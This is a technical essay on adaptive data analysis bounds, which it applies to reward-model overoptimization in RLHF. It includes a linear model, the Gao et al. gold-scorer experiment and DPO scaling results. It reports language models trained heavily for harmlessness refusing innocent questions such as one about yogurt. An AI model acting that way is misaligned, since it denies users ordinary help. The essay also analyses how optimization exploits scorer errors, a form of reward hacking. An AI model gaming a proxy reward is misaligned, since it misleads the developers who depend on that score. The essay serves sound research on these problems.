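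This argument covers only the average gap, but *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) also bounds the chance of a large one. For $\delta=0$, the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $6e^{-\varepsilon^2n}$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 10,000 points, that probability is at most about one in 12 billion.

Differential privacy has two further properties that make it suitable for adaptive analysis. Anything computed from a private output without looking at the data again is also private, so the analyst's next query is private however the analyst chose it. Privacy also composes, meaning that a series of private steps is private as a whole, with a larger $\varepsilon$, even if each step depends on earlier results. Older measures of stability in learning theory lack these properties, so several stable steps in a row could form an unstable analysis.

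The rate at which $\varepsilon$ grows determines how many queries noise can support. Noise of size $\sigma$ makes a single reply private with $\varepsilon$ of about $1/(n\sigma)$. If the costs simply added up, $k$ replies would have a total of $k/(n\sigma)$. The noise can be no larger than $a$, and the total $\varepsilon$ should also be no larger than $a$, so

$$\frac{k}{na}=a\quad\text{and}\quad k=na^2$$

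That is no better than plain averages. But what the replies reveal about any one record partly cancels, and if we let the mechanism exceed its privacy limit with a small probability $\delta$, the total privacy loss grows only like $\sqrt k$. This slower growth is the only reason noise does better than plain averages. The condition becomes $\sqrt k/(na)=a$, which gives $k=(na^2)^2$.

Dwork and colleagues' original proof supports about $n^2a^5$ queries, or 31 in the example, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Bassily and colleagues raised this to $n^2a^4$, or 625. They proved that if a mechanism is private with $\varepsilon$ of about $a$ and its replies are close to the sample averages, then its replies are also close to the population averages.

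In their proof, a hypothetical monitor who knows the population looks at many runs of the game on separate samples and picks the worst reply from all of them. The monitor's choice is itself the output of a private procedure, so it is usually not a badly overfitted query. If the worst reply from a hundred runs is usually acceptable, a bad reply in any single run must be rare. The same bound covers a wider class of statistics, including any that changes by at most $1/n$ when one data point changes.

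*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler proof that doesn't need the monitor. After the game, the sample is redrawn from all the samples that could have led to the same replies, each weighted by its probability. If replies are nearly always close to the averages on the real sample, they must also be close to the averages on the redrawn one. Privacy ensures that the redrawn sample's expected averages are close to those of the population. The proof also gives better numerical bounds, especially at high confidence levels.

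The noise can also be smaller for some queries. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.1 per point, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) gives a private method whose error shrinks with this standard deviation. For 625 queries on 10,000 points, its error for such a classifier would be about one percentage point instead of five, ignoring the constants and logarithms in the sample size.

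### Counting the bits

A second kind of guarantee needs no noise. If everything the analyst has learned from the mechanism fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ different things the analyst could have learned, and at most $2^b$ queries that could come next. This assumes that the analyst's method is fixed, including any random choices. One can list all these queries before drawing the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. The chance that the next plain average misses by more than $a$ is therefore at most

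$$2^b\cdot 2e^{-2na^2}$$

With 10,000 points and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound on the chance that a holdout average misses the true average by more than the tolerance stays below 5% as long as the analyst has received no more than 66 bits from the holdout. That allows 66 yes-or-no answers, but only about five full-precision averages over 10,000 yes-or-no values, because each takes 13.3 bits.

The majority-vote attack needs one bit from each classifier, indicating whether it scored above or below 50%. At 400 bits, the bound allows an error of 12 points, twice the 6 points that the attack achieves.

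A long transcript can have a short description if most replies are predictable. If an analyst asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and only three of the answers are "no", recording which three takes 28 bits. Methods such as Thresholdout and the Ladder use this by returning little information unless a result is surprising.

Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. A single bit can reveal whether a particular person is in the sample, which violates differential privacy. A noisy average can be private even if the mechanism reports it to a hundred decimal places. In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues united the two with a quantity called max-information. For a sample $S$ and an output $Y$, it is

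$$I_\infty(S;Y)=\log_2\max_{s,y}\frac{P[S=s\mid Y=y]}{P[S=s]}$$

Max-information measures how much an output can raise the probability of any particular sample. If it is at most $m$ bits, an event that would have probability $p$ if the sample and output were unrelated has probability at most $2^mp$ for the real ones. Here the event is that the sample's answer to the analyst's next query is off by more than $a$, which has probability at most $2e^{-2na^2}$ for an unrelated sample.

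An output of $b$ bits has max-information of roughly $b$, ignoring some very unlikely outcomes. For a private procedure with $\delta=0$, changing all $n$ records one by one changes an outcome's probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon n}$. This bound is useless in the example, because $\varepsilon n$ is 500 and the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality is only 50. But when the records are independent, their influences mostly cancel, and the factor's exponent is on the order of $\varepsilon^2n$, or 25.

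Max-information adds up across adaptive steps, so an analyst can use a noisy average in one step and a short yes-or-no test in the next and still have a guarantee for the whole analysis. Dwork and colleagues' bounds for private procedures required $\delta=0$, which excludes the efficient composition that allows 625 queries. Feldman and Steinke note that later work also derived results for differential privacy from max-information.

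### The limit on efficient methods

Adding noise to the answers squares the number of adaptive queries a holdout of $n$ data points can answer accurately, to about $n^2$. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient mechanism can do much better, where efficient means that the running time grows no faster than a power of $n$ and of the number of attributes per data point. Hardt and Ullman proved a limit of about $n^3$ queries, and Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered it to about $n^2$ in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. Both results assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

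These limits describe growth in $n$ at a fixed tolerance, such as 0.1. The effect of the tolerance is less certain. Steinke and Ullman's bound does not rule out answering about $n^2a^2$ queries, or 250,000 in the example, while adding noise supports 625. A later proof closes this gap for mechanisms whose replies are also accurate on their own samples. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) makes progress on the remaining mechanisms but does not settle the question.

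In the proofs, an analyst works out which points are in the sample using a type of code designed to trace pirated films. A studio gives each viewer a copy with a different pattern of watermarks, so that if several viewers merge their copies, the studio can still trace the result to them. Here, the sample points correspond to those viewers and the mechanism's replies to the merged copy. The analyst asks about random functions and tracks which data points have values that rise and fall with the replies. Steinke and Ullman's code identifies essentially the whole sample in about $n^2$ queries.

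Once the analyst has identified a point, that point no longer helps the mechanism answer later queries. Eventually, too few useful points remain for the mechanism to answer accurately.

A mechanism could defeat the attack by evaluating each function on points outside its sample, so the analyst encrypts the function's values. The population consists of numbered points, each with its own secret key. A query contains one encrypted value for every point, and the mechanism can decrypt only the values whose keys are in its sample.

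The analyst therefore has to know the entire population, including all the secret keys, but not which points the mechanism received. Few real analysts know that much. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) observe in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* that an analyst who did would have little reason to query a sample.

The data must also have enough attributes. If there are far fewer possible data points than sample points, the sample represents the whole population accurately and adaptivity does no harm. Steinke and Ullman proved, without a cryptographic assumption, that if the number of attributes is around $n^2$, no mechanism can answer more than about $n^2$ queries, even with unlimited computing power. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies as real data of roughly this shape, with hundreds of patients and millions of genome positions.

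### A slow method that escapes the limit

With fewer attributes and enough computing time, a mechanism called private multiplicative weights can answer exponentially many queries. It estimates the population by keeping a weight for every possible data point. It answers each query from this estimate if the result roughly agrees with the sample. Otherwise, it gives a noisy answer from the sample and adjusts the weights to correct the estimate.

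Each correction brings the guess measurably closer to the sample, so there can be at most about $\ln|\mathcal X|/a^2$ corrections, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible data points. Only corrections reveal much about the sample. The required sample size is therefore about

$$n\approx\frac{\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal X|}\,\ln k}{a^3}$$

which grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Lyu and Talwar proved that this is nearly the best possible for mechanisms that are accurate on both the sample and the population.

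The advantage appears only in very large samples. Suppose each data point has 100 yes-or-no attributes and the tolerance is 0.05. With 10,000 points, the formula gives fewer than two queries. With 10 million points, it gives about $10^{65}$ queries, while the formula for noise gives 625 million. But nobody could run the method, because it would have to store and update $2^{100}$ weights, or about $10^{30}$.

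*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives an efficient method for the special case where the mechanism can draw points from a known distribution that gives every data point at least a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its true probability. For example, $\lambda$ is one half in an experiment where a known process generates the inputs and only their yes-or-no labels are unknown. The method stores only the queries that its current summary got wrong. The number of these is limited, so the transcript has a short description, and a bit-counting argument completes the proof.

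The required sample size grows like $\ln k/(\lambda a^4)$. For a tolerance of $a = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the factor multiplying the logarithm is 320,000, so this method doesn't help with 10,000 points either.

### Weaker and stronger opponents

Nissim and colleagues showed that the limit of $n^2$ holds even without the analyst's inside knowledge. In their version, one program chooses the population and draws the sample, and a separate analyst, who can't communicate with that program, asks the queries. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that public-key cryptography exists. The analyst first uses queries to read a public key from the data, one bit at a time, and can then use it to encrypt later queries without knowing the secret keys that decrypt them.

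They also showed that every attack of the known kind needs public-key cryptography if the analyst has no inside knowledge. A mechanism with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so no such attack can defeat it. Some slow mechanism might therefore be able to answer far more than $n^2$ queries from an analyst without inside knowledge, even when the data have a great many attributes.

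Memory, as well as data, can limit how many adaptive queries a mechanism can answer accurately. In *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space*, Dinur, Stemmer and colleagues (2023) considered a mechanism that sees the complete population but must compress it into a summary before the queries begin. If one-way functions exist, an efficient mechanism that answers $k$ queries accurately needs a summary at least as large as about $\sqrt k$ data points. This limit applies to any kind of summary, including a sample of the data.

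Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, studied mechanisms that use no randomness. An analyst with unlimited computing power can work out in advance how such a mechanism would reply for every possible sample. The analyst chooses each query to divide the remaining possible samples into two large groups with different replies, so each accurate reply rules out a substantial fraction of them. The analyst can force an error after about $n\ln n$ queries, far fewer than $n^2$.

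Adding $b$ random bits raises this number only to about $n\ln n+b$, so a mechanism needs many random bits to reach $n^2$. Cohen and colleagues obtained the proof of their general result with ChatGPT. They proved that a mechanism needs no outside randomness against analysts with realistic computing power if pseudorandom generators exist. It can extract a few random bits from its own sample and stretch them into as much apparently random noise as it needs.

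### Guarantees with real constants

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) combines the best available proofs into an explicit bound, constants included, for replies with Gaussian noise. With 10,000 points and 95% confidence, the smallest error it can guarantee is about 0.07, even for a single query. It therefore gives no guarantee at a tolerance of 0.05, where the formula without constants gave 625 queries. Guaranteeing that tolerance for 625 queries takes more than 300,000 points with Gaussian noise and about 1.3 million with data splitting, so noise is better than splitting only in large samples.

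Better proofs could improve these numbers only by a limited amount. Rogers and colleagues tested the noisy mechanism on 5,000 points with an attack that makes many prearranged queries and then a single adaptive one. Even with 50,000 queries, the typical error the attack caused was within a factor of 2.5 of their upper bound on that error.

Most analysts are not trying to cause errors, and Rogers and colleagues designed Guess and Check to benefit from this. The method divides the data into two parts, using the first to guess an answer and a margin of error and the second to check them. If the guess passes, the analyst sees only the guess. If it fails, the method gives a rounded answer from the second part and becomes stricter about later guesses. The guarantee comes from counting the possible transcripts, which are few when failures are rare.

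One test used 30,000 points and 40,000 queries, most of them random and about 200 designed to overfit. The method started with a margin of 0.06 and widened it after each failed check, up to a maximum of 0.17. Only four checks failed, and the margins were valid for all 40,000 answers together at 95% confidence. In the same setting, the explicit bound for noise alone would have allowed errors of almost 0.5. The guarantee also holds against a hostile analyst, but such an analyst would make more checks fail, and the margins would soon be too wide to be useful.

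## Applying the holdout results to a reward model

In their survey, Liu and colleagues compare optimization against a reward model to the repeated analysis of one dataset. They write that optimization moves a language model's responses away from those used to train the scorer, a shift that "resembles feedback loops in adaptive data analysis". They make the comparison only in that sentence and prove no theorem about it. They list the way optimization amplifies a scorer's errors as an open problem.

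The holdout theorems concern averages over a random sample, so applying them to RLHF requires identifying that sample. It could be the comparisons that people made or the prompts on which developers score a language model. The theorems don't apply directly to the frozen scorer, because it is not a sample.

| Term | Human labels | Prompts | Frozen scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | The recorded comparisons | The prompts in the test or training set | None |
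| Query | How often does this rule agree with the annotators? | What does this language model score on average? | What does this response score? |
| Answer | Agreement on the recorded comparisons | Average score on these prompts | The exact proxy score |
| Population value | Agreement on all comparisons from the same source | Average score on all prompts from the same source | None; the searcher wants the true reward |
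| Analyst | Whoever trains and selects scorers | Whoever trains and selects language models | The search |

### What the theorems cover

The prompts are the part of the setup that most closely matches the holdout in the theory. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random, rescales the reward model's scores to between 0 and 1, and measures each new version of a language model by its average score on those prompts. Each measurement is a statistical query. If earlier results influence the next version, the queries are adaptive, and the limits for a holdout of 1,000 points apply.

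Now suppose that the average rises from 0.50 to 0.70 on those prompts, but only to 0.66 on fresh ones. The theorems bound the missing 0.04, which came from fitting the particular prompts. They don't tell the developer how much of the other 0.16 is real, because the same reward model scored the fresh prompts. Write $\hat R_S$ for the average proxy score on the sampled prompts, $\hat R$ for the average over all prompts, and $R^*$ for the average true reward. Then

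$$\hat R_S-R^*=(\hat R_S-\hat R)+(\hat R-R^*)$$

The theorems bound $\hat R_S-\hat R$. The remainder, $\hat R-R^*$, is the average scorer error, and more prompts do nothing to reduce it.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a case where this remainder matters. When harmlessness carried most of the weight in training, language models refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a held-out reward model penalized them. Even if a developer averaged the training reward model's scores over every possible prompt, the refusals would still count as improvements.

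The human comparisons used to train the scorer also fit the theory, but a search against the frozen scorer queries only the scorer, so even a million scores can't reveal anything about the comparisons that isn't already in the scorer's parameters. If the developer had trained the scorer with a differentially private method, the guarantee that Dwork and colleagues use for holdouts would cover anything the search computed from the scores, however many queries it made.

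Ordinary training is not private, so the privacy guarantee doesn't apply to it. Counting bits doesn't help either, because at a tolerance of 0.05, a set of 8,000 comparisons supports a guarantee for only about 50 bits of output, and even a small scorer has a million trainable parameters. Private training would guarantee only that a rule agreeing with, say, 70% of the recorded comparisons would agree with about 70% of new comparisons from the same source. The annotators could still be wrong, and the search could still produce responses unlike any they compared.

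### Why a frozen scorer is not a holdout

A holdout's errors come from the luck of the draw. Another sample would give different errors, and for a query chosen in advance they average to zero over many samples. To look at a reward model this way, imagine collecting fresh labels from the same source and training the scorer again, many times over. Let $\bar r$ be the average score that a response receives from all these scorers. The scorer error splits into two parts:

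$$e=(\hat r-\bar r)+(\bar r-r^*)$$

The part $\hat r-\bar r$ changes with each retraining, so it behaves like sampling noise. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound that covers it. Suppose an analyst could report any of several results, each with noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the analyst's choice carries $I$ nats of information about the noise, the reported result is too high by at most

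$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

on average. For a reward model, $\sigma$ describes how much a response's score varies between retrained scorers.

The part $\bar r-r^*$ is systematic bias. It is the same in every retraining, and no theorem about reusing a sample bounds it. Unlimited labels wouldn't necessarily remove it, since $\bar r$ depends on which responses the annotators compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows this for a reward model trained on infinitely many comparisons. If no set of scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, training finds the scores that best fit the comparisons in the data, and comparing different responses leads to different scores.

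The holdout theorems also assume that the analyst knows nothing about the sample at the start, which is why the first query is safe. But a reward model's biases may be widely known, and anyone who knows that a scorer overrates long answers can exploit that bias without querying it.

### A linear example

The holdout guarantees don't carry over to a reward model, but a search can still combine many scores to exploit the model's fixed errors, much as the majority-vote attack exploits a holdout's random errors. An invented example shows how much faster this can be than best-of-n.

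Represent each response to a prompt by $d=1{,}000$ numbers, called features. In the starting model's responses, the features are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For now, all responses have the same true reward. The scorer error is a weighted sum of the features,

$$e(y)=w_1y_1+w_2y_2+\dots+w_dy_d$$

where the weights form a vector $w$ of length $s$, so the error has a standard deviation of $s$.

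The linear form has some basis in practice, because the last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum of features. Liu and colleagues list language models with 768 to 12,288 such features. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) also use Gaussian features and a linear error to analyze best-of-n, but they warn that this is not a realistic model of language.

Suppose two searches receive the same $n$ random responses and the same $n$ scores. One of them, best-of-n, returns the response with the highest score. The error in that score averages $2.5s$ for 100 responses and $3.2s$ for 1,000.

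The adaptive search treats each score as an equation with 1,000 unknown weights. It can solve for $w$ exactly with 1,000 equations, but with fewer it can recover only the part of $w$ that lies in the directions its $n$ responses span. On average, this part has $n/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so moving one unit in the estimated direction raises the error by about $s\sqrt{n/d}$.

The search then shifts the starting model's whole distribution by a distance of $\sqrt d$ in that direction, which means adding the same vector to every response. This distance, 31.6, is also the length of a typical response's feature vector. The average error rises by about

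$$\sqrt d\times s\sqrt{n/d}=s\sqrt n$$

| Queries | Error gained by best-of-n | Error gained by adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 3.2s |
| 100 | 2.5s | 10.0s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 31.6s |

Best-of-n would need roughly $10^{23}$ samples to reach $10s$. The search could choose all its queries in advance, so only its last step is adaptive. Queries beyond the first 1,000 add no information. If the error has the same direction for every prompt, the search can reuse those 1,000 scores for all later prompts, whereas best-of-1,000 would need 10 million scores for 10,000 prompts.

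*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes the same contrast for test sets, and Russo and Zou give an even closer example. An analyst measures $k$ features, none of which has a real effect, averages each over $N$ data points, and combines the averages into the strongest possible pattern. The false effect is about $\sigma\sqrt{k/N}$.

With a hundred times as much data, the analyst's false effect would be ten times smaller. The reward model example has no equivalent of the sample size $N$, because repeating a query gives a score with the same error.

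### Why the same scores can do more damage

Both searches see the same 100 scores, but best-of-n uses only the identity of the winner. The winner's identity carries $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, of information, so Russo and Zou's bound limits the average error to $3.0s$. If the search doesn't know the error's direction in advance, the bound also implies that an error of $10s$ takes at least 50 nats. The adaptive search can get this much because it uses the exact value of every score.

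*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes the principle that, when data is reused, limiting information limits bias. This principle also applies to a reward model, even though the model's error is fixed, because the search still has to find the error's direction from the scores.

### The example on the other two yardsticks

The adaptive search has a much larger KL divergence than best-of-100. Shifting a Gaussian distribution with unit variances by a distance $t$ gives a divergence of $t^2/2$ nats, so a shift of $\sqrt{1{,}000}$ gives 500 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100.

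There is a ceiling on what any method can gain for a given number of nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that if a reward's tails under the starting model are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average can rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Mroueh notes that no algorithm can break this limit. Aminian and colleagues also give a square-root limit for bounded rewards. Mroueh's argument applies to any function of the response, so it also limits the scorer error, with $\sigma=s$.

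| Search | Queries | KL divergence (nats) | Error gained | Ceiling at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100 | 3.6 | 2.5s | 2.7s |
| Best-of-n | 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2s | 3.4s |
| Adaptive | 100 | 500 | 10.0s | 31.6s |
| Adaptive | 1,000 | 500 | 31.6s | 31.6s |

With 1,000 queries, the adaptive search reaches the ceiling, and best-of-n is only slightly below it. The two lie on nearly the same curve, but the adaptive search is much farther along it. With 100 queries, the adaptive search falls well below the curve, because 90% of the squared length of its move is in directions that don't affect the score.

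Because the curve flattens, dividing each gain by its nats makes any long move look harmless. A fairer comparison is how many nats each search needs to reach the same error. With 100 queries, the adaptive search must move a distance of 7.9, or about 31 nats, to gain $2.5s$, while best-of-n needs 3.6 nats. With 1,000 queries, the adaptive search needs 5.3 nats to gain $3.2s$, while best-of-n needs 5.9. The adaptive search therefore uses far more nats than best-of-n when it has few queries and about the same number when it has many.

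The third yardstick is the rise in the proxy score, and using it requires true reward to vary. Let true reward be another weighted sum of the features, unrelated to the error, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and set $s=0.6$. The search can only estimate the direction in which the proxy score rises. A shift in that direction raises true reward and error, on average, in proportion to their variances, and best-of-n divides its gain between them in the same way.

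| Search | Queries | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true reward | Scorer error gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-n | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Adaptive | 1,000 | 31.6 | 20.2 | 11.4 |

With 100 queries, the adaptive search accumulates four times as much error per query as best-of-n, and with 1,000 it accumulates about ten times as much. It also gains true reward faster by the same factors, and error makes up 36% of the rise in proxy score in every row. A developer who stopped either search at a proxy gain of 2.5 would gain 1.6 points of true reward.

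In this model, then, adaptivity mainly buys speed per query. It doesn't make the search favor error over quality, and true reward never falls.

### What breaks the example

The 36% stays constant only if true reward keeps rising in a straight line. Suppose instead that moving a distance $t$ in the direction of rising score changes true reward by $0.64t-0.02t^2$, while the proxy score still rises by $t$. For example, more detail in an answer might help at first and then become tiresome.

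True reward now peaks at a distance of 16, where it has risen by 5.1. Best-of-1,000 doesn't reach that distance, and it raises the proxy score by 3.2 and true reward by 1.9. The adaptive search with 1,000 queries moves the full distance of 31.6 but raises true reward by only 0.2, so 99% of its proxy gain is error.

The search does damage because it moves too far. If it stopped at a distance of 16, it would gain 5.1, more than best-of-n could gain with any practical number of samples. Best-of-n is safer here only because it can't move far. Mroueh derives a similar pattern more generally. If the scorer's overrating grows quickly enough with KL divergence, the ceiling on true reward is the square-root curve minus a penalty that also depends on KL.

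Curvature can also be a problem for independent sampling. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the scorer penalizes each sampled answer by its squared distance from the scorer's own prediction. Drawing more samples steadily reduces the final error if the scorer's weights are close enough to the true ones, but if they are far off, it can just bring the chosen answer closer to the scorer's wrong prediction.

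Real searches also move outside the distribution the scorer was trained on, sometimes well before 500 nats. Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model, which uses at most 5.2 nats. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Declines like these cannot occur in the linear example.

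Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical responses that the scorer overrates. When they subtracted a penalty for atypical responses from the score, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was 81.1%, which supports their explanation. A search that can move the distribution much farther than best-of-n should encounter more of these responses, although they didn't test such a search.

The limit that kept both searches on one curve does not hold when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the scorer is exact, except that it gives 1,000 extra points to one response in a million. The error then has a standard deviation of 1. Raising the probability of the overrated responses to 1% adds 10 points of average error and requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. With a Gaussian error of the same standard deviation, 0.08 nats could add at most 0.4 points. Kwa and colleagues proved that when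 the error is heavy-tailed, a distribution can have an arbitrarily large average error and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Slightly heavier tails raise the ceiling more for a search that moves far. For one class of such errors, Mroueh's ceiling has an extra term, $c\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $c$ measures how heavy the tail is. If $c=0.1s$, the ceiling rises from $2.7s$ to $3.1s$ at 3.6 nats, and from $31.6s$ to $81.6s$ at 500 nats.

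Heavy tails can also slow the adaptive search. If the overrated responses have nothing in common with their neighbors, the scores of other responses don't help locate them, and any search would need around a million queries to find one.

A search also can't change each feature of a text separately. Adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer, and there may be no text with the features the search has calculated. Suppose the language model's responses vary in only ten independent directions. Ten queries then reveal the error completely, and a shift of $\sqrt{10}$ gains $3.2s$. Best-of-n needs about 1,000 samples to match that gain, so the adaptive search is still much faster, but its gain is far below $31.6s$. The number of features in a scorer's last layer is therefore a poor guide to how much a search can exploit.

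Finally, a search with access to the scorer's parameters can compute the gradient directly instead of inferring it from scores. The gradient shows how the score would change with each feature. In the linear example, one gradient reveals all 1,000 weights, so counting queries is no longer useful.

However, gradients don't make the resulting text more natural. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided method to search for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly. After 1,000 steps, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chat model's own responses. The chat model would write that sequence with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. Making it produce the sequence just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. Selecting high-scoring ordinary responses would raise the average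 far more for the same KL divergence.

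## Reinforcement learning and local search against a frozen scorer

The linear example suggests that a real search that learns from its scores should need far fewer queries than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score. It also suggests that, at that score, error should make up about the same share of the gain for both methods. Researchers have optimized language models, images, proteins and drug molecules against frozen scorers, and their results bear on both predictions, although few of them counted queries.

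### The gold-scorer experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold scorer, in place of human judges. The gold scorer labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each as preferred, and 90,000 of these labels were available for training proxy scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each frozen proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts the model toward responses that scored well in the latest batch. The gold scorer graded the results on a scale where the starting model averages zero.

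One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples, the top-scoring answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was about a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold scorer rated the pothole answer above the correct one, the sponge, so its scores are the truth here only by definition. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

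Gao and colleagues fitted these curves with $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance from the starting model. The average gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it turn down sooner. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the curve is back at the starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and takes 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence to fall back to zero.

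The experimenters chose both formulas by trying several shapes and keeping the ones that fitted, not by deriving them from a theory. They note that the second can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy scorers held up better. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ worked for all of them, and only $\beta$ shrank as the scorer grew. Small changes in $\beta$ greatly affect the peak. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

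A larger language model, by contrast, did not exploit the scorer faster. The model with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

Independent Gaussian errors can't make true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. This is their interpretation of $\beta$, and they did not test it separately.

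They also added a KL penalty to the reward. This raised the proxy score that the model reached at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty only stopped training early, and it left a wider gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that other training settings might give a different result. PPO has a built-in limit on how far each update moves the model from its recent self, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

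### The same curves counted in queries

For best-of-n, the distance $d$ can be converted directly into a number of queries. A search with 1,000 samples per prompt has $d=2.4$, and one with 60,000 has $d=3.2$, so sixty times as many scores increase the distance by only 30%. If the gold score peaked at 100 samples, the fitted curve would return to its starting level at about 5 million samples.

Reinforcement learning increases $d$ much faster than best-of-n does. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If every step uses the same number of scores, doubling the scores roughly doubles $d$, whereas doubling best-of-n from 1,000 samples to 2,000 increases it by 6%. A training run that has reached 10 nats would reach about 40 if the number of steps doubled. Best-of-n would need roughly $6\times10^{17}$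 samples per prompt to reach 40 nats.

This fits the first prediction but does not test it directly, because Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal KL divergence and at equal proxy scores, not at equal numbers of queries.

The second prediction held approximately in their comparison at equal proxy scores. Early in training, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, so more of its proxy gain was error. Later it reached a higher gold score than best-of-n ever did. A developer would therefore have preferred best-of-n if stopping both searches early, but reinforcement learning if able to find each method's peak.

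The gold scorer and the proxies were all language models from the same family, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlated reward models may make the setting unrealistic. They saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, where a model answers questions using web search.

### Overoptimization with no scorer to query

True quality can rise and then fall even without a search that queries a scorer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on recorded comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. These methods have no separate reward model, so training doesn't involve scoring new responses.

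Researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew. Models with loose limits did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, and further training made them worse.

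Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore can't distinguish the two formulas, and the good fit of the logarithmic one isn't evidence that reinforcement learning was used.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao's experiment. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three methods. The two findings are compatible because the language model also serves as the reward model in direct methods, so a larger model may help for the same reason that a larger proxy scorer did.

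Rafailov and colleagues found overoptimization in models that had never received a score for anything they wrote. Moving far from the starting model based on limited comparisons was enough to cause it. Such feedback may still speed up overoptimization, but a falling curve alone is not evidence that it did.

### Small steps in image generation

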